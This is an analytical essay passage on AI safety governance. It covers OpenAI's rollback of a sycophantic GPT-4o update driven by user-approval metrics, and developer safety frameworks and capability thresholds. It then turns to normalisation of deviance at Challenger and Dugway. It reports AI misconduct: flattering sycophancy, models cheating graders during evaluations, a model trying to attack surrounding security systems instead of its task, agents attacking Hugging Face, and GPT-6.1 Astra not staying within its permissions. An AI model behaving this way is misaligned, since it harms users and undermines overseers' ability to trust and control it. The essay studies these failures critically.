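The accounts are easier to reconcile on usage, since OpenAI lists usage patterns among its A/B test measures. Altman's statement that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic supports the Times's account of the rollback, since those updates would include GG. OpenAI went back to GG rather than an older version to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

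### The same signal in training and at launch

OpenAI relied on user approval both to shape the model's behaviour during training and to judge at launch whether that behaviour was good. Either failure could have happened without the other. HH might not have become sycophantic if the reward signals had been better balanced, and managers could have stopped it, however it had been trained, by acting on the testers' unease.

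The two failures were worse in combination, because a model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval. The A/B test was therefore poorly suited to revealing that training had gone too far. The testers could have caught it, because they judged the model against the Model Spec as well as by whether they liked it.

This reliance on approval began before the April update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, quote someone who worked on GPT-4o describing its effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. The longer text of their Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily in this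 way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers to the same question. Some staff had warned that overusing these preferences could make the model unsafe.

### Did the metric distort the launch decision?

As at Texas City, blaming the metric requires evidence that results on it stayed good while the goal suffered, and that the incentive explains this gap better than other causes do.

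Users in the trial preferred HH, so it did well on the product metric. But if the goal was a model that followed OpenAI's own rules, HH fell short, because the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones OpenAI wanted.

The update was fully available for only a few days, and it is not known how many people it harmed. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died, but it did not link these cases to this update in particular. OpenAI and others also say it is unsettled how often chatbots cause such crises and how often the person would have become ill anyway. The cases are a reason to worry about GPT-4o in general, but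 they provide little evidence about the effects of this update.

OpenAI's managers knew that sycophancy was a risk, which counts against the main alternative explanation, that they released HH out of ignorance. That explanation has some support, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and withdrew HH within days of seeing how it behaved in public. But the company says that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested an earlier model in 2020, when an app called Replika was using it to create chatbot companions, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

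Ignorance explains the return to GG less well, because Altman had by then publicly acknowledged that more than one update was too sycophantic. Lack of money doesn't explain either decision well, since OpenAI could have funded a few weeks of work to build a test, although competition made any delay unattractive. Bad luck probably played some part in HH, because its faults seem to have come from several changes interacting.

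Nobody has shown that anyone's pay in April 2025 depended on return rates, the way bonuses at Texas City partly depended on injury rates. Most likely, managers sincerely thought the trial was better evidence than the testers' unease, and they worked in a company that already saw higher usage as good news. The quick withdrawal of HH is some evidence against greed, but it isn't decisive because public ridicule was also bad for business.

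### The case for return visits and against expert taste

OpenAI defends its use of return visits as a metric in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came to do. It says it tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also argues that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will keep subscribing.

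This is a reasonable argument for most users. Someone who returns every day for help with spreadsheets is probably getting that help. But people also return to things they depend on, and a high return rate could reflect either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may have used it more, so the study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does suggest that usage is a poor measure of whether someone is thriving.

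An average can also hide harm to a small group. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. If an update made ChatGPT worse for all of them and slightly more pleasant for everyone else, the average rating would go up.

Expert taste also has problems. The team that objected to HH had spent years making ChatGPT warmer and more like a friend, so its instincts were not obviously a safeguard against excessive warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying customers. Altman admitted the launch was botched, according to Roytburg (2025). One user told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

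Researchers can also overestimate how much users care about what researchers value. Several OpenAI employees told The Information that improvements in the model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users. Without usage data, the company might have taken much longer to notice. Users also exposed the problems with HH through complaints that described what the model had said, information that a count of thumbs-up clicks does not contain.

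The numbers were worth considering in the launch decision because they were good evidence that people liked HH. But they were very weak evidence that it was safe, since people might like the suspected fault.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

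OpenAI has largely kept its promise to measure more. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an offline sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the drop in the offline score may partly reflect training to suit the scoring method. An outside team from Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media did judge GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

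OpenAI made a further update on 3 October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI then added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania to its standard pre-launch checks.

Pressure to increase usage also grew. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that made daily use an explicit target. One of its goals was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals", as Schechner and colleagues reported. He thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it.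 An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

That month executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, according to the article that Low reposted. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, and nothing in the article suggests that they had raised a safety concern, so this doesn't appear to be a repeat of April. It shows that deadlines still mattered a great deal, but not that OpenAI had broken its promise.

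OpenAI later released two models with mixed safety results. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse on offline mental health tests than the October version of GPT-5, but better than the August version. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant despite lower offline scores in some safety categories. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm during online trials and would investigate the disparity after launch. On separate tests that simulate conversations, OpenAI reported that the new model scored 0.985 on mental health, down from 1.000 for its predecessor, and 0.992 on emotional reliance, up from 0.952.

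Choosing the online result can be sensible, because OpenAI's offline tests deliberately use difficult conversations that few people have. But online trials can easily miss a rare failure. If a new version doubled the rate of dangerous responses from one to two in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 responses would contain, on average, only one more dangerous response.

It remains unclear whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because testers disliked a model that users preferred. Outsiders can rarely tell, because companies seldom announce updates they decide not to release. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes.

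OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, or about 100,000 people according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). To Vima reported that OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then, retiring it would have reduced usage only slightly, so the decision does not show how OpenAI would treat a harmful model that was still driving growth.

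Growth remained a concern. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a default model that draws more on users' past chats, files and connected Gmail accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A year earlier, the company had found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

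## Danger thresholds set and tested by the companies they bind

OpenAI published new rules for dangerous models on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The rules, called the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. They do not cover flattery. For the three abilities, OpenAI had promised to decide in advance how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

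A safety framework is a developer's policy that links capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability, to the safeguards the developer says it will apply. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish frameworks, but each company still writes its own thresholds, runs many of the tests and judges the results.

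### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for known types of biological and chemical weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's staff test whether a model can do this. If it can, the company adds filters that block dangerous conversations, controls on who is exempt from the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough.

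Executives also make the final decision at OpenAI, after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation, according to The Decoder.

This resembles biosafety levels, which require stronger containment for more dangerous pathogens. However, the government writes the list of select agents and inspects the laboratories that hold them.

### Four choices that can change the result

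The developer has to choose which test to use, how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, what score counts as dangerous, and how to interpret the threshold's wording.

Anthropic's 2023 policy fixed some of these choices in advance. It specified certain tests, set aside 1% of computing power for bringing out a model's abilities, and called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these rules with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate a reliable margin.

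Anthropic also reviewed how well it had kept to the old rules and listed four shortfalls in its public log of the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, staff had replaced the specified tasks for testing autonomy, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

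Leaving out repeated attempts can greatly change a test's result. If a model completes a dangerous task on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If the danger threshold is a 50% chance of success, the model is well below it with one attempt and well above it with ten. Allowing ten attempts is more realistic if an attacker can tell which one worked, but not if each failed attempt takes months or attracts the police.

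The wording leaves even more room for interpretation because Anthropic gives no figure for how much help is "significant". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 2% to 3%, one reader could call that a 50% increase and another an increase of one percentage point.

### Three time horizons for one model

The choice of scoring rule can change a model's measured ability even when nobody disputes what the model did. METR, the outside evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the scoring rule, and cautioned that they were not robust.

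Scorers may have to decide how to treat runs in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks its work. Suppose a model honestly completes half of all six-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Suppose also that it cheats in 40% of the runs it would otherwise fail.

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Time horizon of the invented model |
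|---|---|
| As a failure | 6 hours |
| Not at all, by leaving out those runs | 10 hours |
| As a success | 30 hours |

Anthropic's early policy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a benchmark for autonomy. If the threshold were eight hours, the invented model would be below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. If the model cheated in half of the runs it would otherwise fail, it would have no finite time horizon under the third rule, because it would appear to succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length.

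None of these rules for scoring cheating is simply correct. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no flaw to exploit, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. A developer that reports a single figure should at least explain how it scored such runs, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell how much the scoring rule affected the result.

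### What a biology score leaves out

Tests are an especially poor measure of danger in biology, where the easiest ones to run are written questions. In the *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) asked virologists and AI models difficult questions about practical laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

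In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out a series of tasks with either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group.

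Anyone relying on written questions would probably have expected AI to help more. Such questions test whether a model can answer correctly, but a novice also has to ask for the right help, notice mistakes and work carefully by hand.

However, the trial does not show that AI help is harmless, because so few people finished that it could have missed even a large effect. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

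The trial used models from mid-2025, and far stronger ones were available by the time the results appeared. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps a trained team. A positive result would not have established a high risk either, because an attacker would have to do more than complete laboratory tasks.

Anthropic has described the same difficulty from a developer's side. In a post explaining its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, which it did not name, and called the results ambiguous. Later that year, in the reply to critics that thezvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" (trials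 of how much AI helps people with biology), but he gave no figures.

When the evidence doesn't clearly show whether a model has crossed a company's threshold, the threshold doesn't determine what the company should do. Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025 and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company could have cited the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

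### What Anthropic dropped and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Taken literally, this meant Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind, but a footnote allowed it to lower them if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

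Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include security strong enough to resist theft by many state-backed attackers, which Anthropic had previously listed among its own future obligations. Anthropic also stopped setting out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, but kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.

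Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it is significantly ahead in building a model capable enough to transform research, but cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. In both situations, Anthropic itself judges where its competitors stand.

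In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve any report whose argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. Some reports will also go to outside reviewers. Anthropic also publishes a list of goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress against them.

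Anthropic's main argument for the change was that pausing alone would not make the world safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also cited the ambiguity of its thresholds, slow government action, and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards, the strictest of which the think tank RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

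Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is unusually direct evidence of Goodhart's law because a company is describing pressure on its own measurements, but the account also suited Anthropic, which was arguing for a looser policy.

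Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and noted that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself.

One of the Roadmap's first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic reported on 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, that it had met this goal. The goal had an old weakness of targets, in that it measured an output, launching projects, rather than whether the model weights were safer. Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should be more informative.

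### How the wording moved

The February rewrite was one of many changes, which Anthropic records in a public log alongside the old versions.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed up to six months between full rounds of testing, instead of three | The shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | It clarified which abilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
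| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | The biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users, not from theft by a few employees |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | The new wording matched the danger better |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research | The threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

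Some of these changes are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In February 2026, a model reached the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help an attacker make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also covers weapons comparable to COVID-19, which is stricter. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is probably harder to meet than "significantly help" and therefore looser.

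Anthropic more clearly raised its threshold for AI research. Until February 2026, a model reached the first level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

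If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and its Risk Reports now cover similar topics. The practical loss may therefore be small, although Anthropic no longer has to conclude that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

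In July, Anthropic specified what would not count as crossing the new threshold. If AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay constant, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed on grounds of speed. The company reasoned that progress might then continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. This reasoning makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but less sense if the danger is that AI systems do so much of the research that people can no longer check it. A second test covers the extreme case in which models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

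### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its framework as a "living document" and has since changed it considerably. The original allowed a release only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version classifies models by capability instead. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

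Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's conditions included publicly acknowledging any such adjustment. Safety experts were divided, and some praised the company for publishing the update voluntarily. The change from the old "medium" limit was also less drastic than it sounds, because that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. A very capable model with excellent safeguards could in principle have qualified for release under either version.

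The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that the new version explained more sensibly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the framework was a weak commitment because OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complained that the framework applied only to specific dangers that OpenAI could name and measure. Sycophancy in GPT-4o is a fair example of a problem it leaves out.

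GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that the model met this definition.

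OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it found ways to break into both.

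On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical, although it could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development, partly because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

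OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI had more discretion in making this judgement than in applying the threshold. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past other filters and monitoring, so it is not the share of attacks that would succeed. OpenAI did not announce a refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

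OpenAI also tested whether both models would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, even if Astra made no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, and higher in real use if conditions there differ from the tests. On 22 September, the company updated some of its evaluations of Astra's behaviour and added the new results to an appendix of the system card, its report on the model's tests (OpenAI, 2026). Updating a test after release can correct a fault, but it also makes models harder to compare unless the company keeps the old results, as OpenAI seems to have done.

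### Will a company move its own threshold?

Critics often object that a company that sets its own threshold will move it once it gets in the way. This assumes that crossing the threshold has unwelcome consequences, that the evidence is open to interpretation, that the people who would face those consequences make the decision, and that nobody outside can stop them.

The harm to a company from crossing a threshold is the easiest part of the argument to establish. A pause could lose it customers, investors and staff to competitors. But the harm varies, and Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards placed only a reasonable burden on its operations. A company may even gain from declaring a model dangerous, since some customers will see this as proof that the model is powerful. The argument is therefore much stronger for thresholds that would stop development than for those that require better filters.

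The evidence is often ambiguous, as it is in biology, but it was less ambiguous for Astra because a working attack on a well-protected system is hard to dismiss. Written thresholds probably constrain a company more when a test can produce the dangerous result itself rather than only a proxy for it.

The companies mostly control the decision themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees could expose a bad decision, but since July 2026 Anthropic has only had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with 200 of them, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Those staff still get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic's stated reasons for the change were that the company had grown and some of the information was very sensitive.

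Outsiders have some influence, though less than a regulator would. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic lost some people's trust when it dropped its commitment, partly because it had never corrected the impression that the promise was binding. New laws also require some disclosure. But both companies have written separate documents to meet legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. A company can change these additional practices more easily than the ones the law requires.

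If all four premises hold, a company will be strongly tempted to move its threshold, but it may not do so. Its managers may care about the danger, expect the public to notice, or fear what an accident would do to the business. The record fits the weaker claim that companies tend to rewrite thresholds as their models approach them, and that the new wording is often less strict.

### When a revision is learning

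Amodei has defended Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility, and there is a good case for some of them. Nobody in 2023 knew what models could do in 2026, or which tests would still be useful. Holding a company to a poor test can waste the time of the people best placed to find a better one. If staff spend every third month hurrying through the same evaluations, as Anthropic says they did, a longer interval between evaluations may improve safety.

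The direction of a change to a threshold shows more clearly than its timing whether a company is learning or drifting. A company under pressure will change a threshold when a model gets close to it, but so will an honest one, because that is when vague wording starts to cause problems. Learning should sometimes make a policy stricter. Anthropic's revisions partly pass this test. The company added thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and now counts less destructive weapons as catastrophic, but its largest change removed its most demanding obligation.

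Another useful check is whether a new test gives results less convenient for the company than the old one did. OpenAI replaced a public test that Astra might have seen in training, and the new test uncovered attacks using previously unknown flaws, which strengthened the case for declaring the model Critical. A company that only wanted a lower score would have had little reason to build the new test.

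### GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies have also kept some standards when doing so was burdensome. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters for biological and chemical weapons. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and users complain about them.

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

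OpenAI wrote those standards, ran the tests and enforced the result against itself while competing hard for users. It could have redefined reliability or released the model with a warning. The fact that it did neither is strong evidence against the claim that a company will always move a threshold that gets in its way.

Other motives could have contributed. The decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when politicians and the press were watching OpenAI closely, and another uncontrolled agent would have badly hurt its business. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back the successor cost less than it would have with nothing else to sell. The standard that stopped the release concerned whether the model would obey limits, rather than how capable it was, so the case is better evidence about OpenAI's alignment requirements than about its capability thresholds.

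OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. If OpenAI eventually releases GPT-6.1 Astra, publishing the model's failing results from September alongside its later passing ones would help outsiders judge the standard.

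## How a record without disaster comes to be taken as proof of safety

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed a test. Stopping is harder when the record is good and the only known problem is a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. People who work with such a fault for long enough may stop seeing it as a fault.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and the cold might stop the seals from working. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection.

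The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the launch decision back through years of records in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas was never meant to damage the O-rings, but in 1981 engineers found that it had. They studied the damage and judged it acceptable, and the flights continued. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it seem more normal. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. The same pattern appeared at Texas City, where operators did not report high liquid levels in the tower.

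On one space shuttle flight before the Challenger accident, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when the damage went a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers did not understand.

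*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knowingly breaks safety rules after deciding that the benefits are worth it. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. They also followed NASA's procedures, which let them formally accept a known fault.

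Normalisation of deviance also differs from goal displacement, in which people keep to a rule but lose sight of its purpose. Suppose a laboratory must report every spill. A technician who hides one to avoid a reprimand is deliberately breaking the rule. A safety officer who spends all day perfecting the wording of spill reports has displaced the goal. Staff who stop reporting small spills because none has ever made anyone ill have normalised deviance. Punishment may deter the technician, but it will do little to deter staff who don't think they are doing anything wrong.

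### What keeps a fault looking normal

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers. One is production pressure, the push to deliver on time and at low cost. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its officials wanted proof that flying would be unsafe when they should have wanted proof that it was safe.

Thiokol's engineers could not supply that proof, partly because they compared the temperatures only of flights with O-ring damage, among which they saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission later added the undamaged flights, which provided much of the evidence against launching in the cold. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven launches with damage would include the four coldest would be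 about 1 in 300.

A run of successes gives false assurance and makes such evidence easy to overlook, because people count the successes without examining them. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. After 24 flights without a loss, a risk of up to about 12% per flight was still statistically plausible. Feynman found that some managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

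A good record can also mislead people when they apply it to a different system. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, and pilots did not know about key differences. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

Vaughan called the third mechanism structural secrecy. Dividing work among departments and passing reports up a hierarchy is enough to lose information, even if nobody hides anything. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open. A similar valve had already stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and an engineer at the company that made both reactors had warned in writing of what could follow, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

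In the fourth mechanism, independent oversight weakens as regulators come to trust the organisations they regulate and check less for themselves. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the certification work.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, used to supply killed anthrax to laboratories developing detectors and other defences against biological weapons. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports that from 2004 to 2015 Dugway sent 194 laboratories and contractors around the world 575 shipments that still contained live anthrax. The Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* reports that nobody fell ill and 31 people were treated as a precaution.

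Dugway staff irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then tried to grow survivors from a small part of each batch. If nothing grew, they issued a "death certificate", and recipients could handle the material without special protective equipment. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) says that all 86 batches passed this test. In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax in its sample. The CDC then developed a new test. Dugway used it on the 33 batches it still had and found live spores, at low concentrations, in 17 of them.

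Passing the test for live spores was weaker evidence of safety than the certificate implied. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that Dugway tested only 5% of each batch, the smallest share among the four military laboratories that handled anthrax. If a batch contains *k* live spores, scattered at random, the chance that the tested part contains none of them is 0.95^*k*. With ten live spores, that chance is 60%. Even if the test detects every live spore in its sample, a batch that passes could plausibly contain up to about 58. Federal rules allowed none, but Dugway could be certain of that only by testing the whole batch, which would have left nothing to ship.

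But small samples probably don't explain everything. If each of the 17 bad batches had contained ten live spores, the chance of all of them passing would have been about 1 in 6,000. Either the batches contained even fewer live spores, or the test also missed live spores in the samples it checked. In a July 2015 review, the Pentagon suspected that injured spores might grow too slowly for the test to detect them. The U.S. Army could not rule out that spores had recovered in storage, in which case some of the certificates were correct when staff signed them.

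If the test had a blind spot, it had the same one every time, so each repeat pass added little evidence even though the 86 passes looked independent.

Dugway's test did catch some anthrax that had survived irradiation. Daniel Sosin of CDC told a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), that anthrax had grown after several production runs and that Dugway had routinely sent those runs back for more radiation. He thought Dugway should have realised that its method had too thin a margin of safety. Much as NASA had with its damaged O-ring, staff could easily have taken these results as evidence of safety, since each batch they sent back seemed to show that the check worked.

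Dugway's records showed that radiation had failed to kill the anthrax 20% of the time, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). Dugway's staff could have worked out before 2015 that, at that rate, even a test that caught nine bad batches in ten would let about two of the 86 through.

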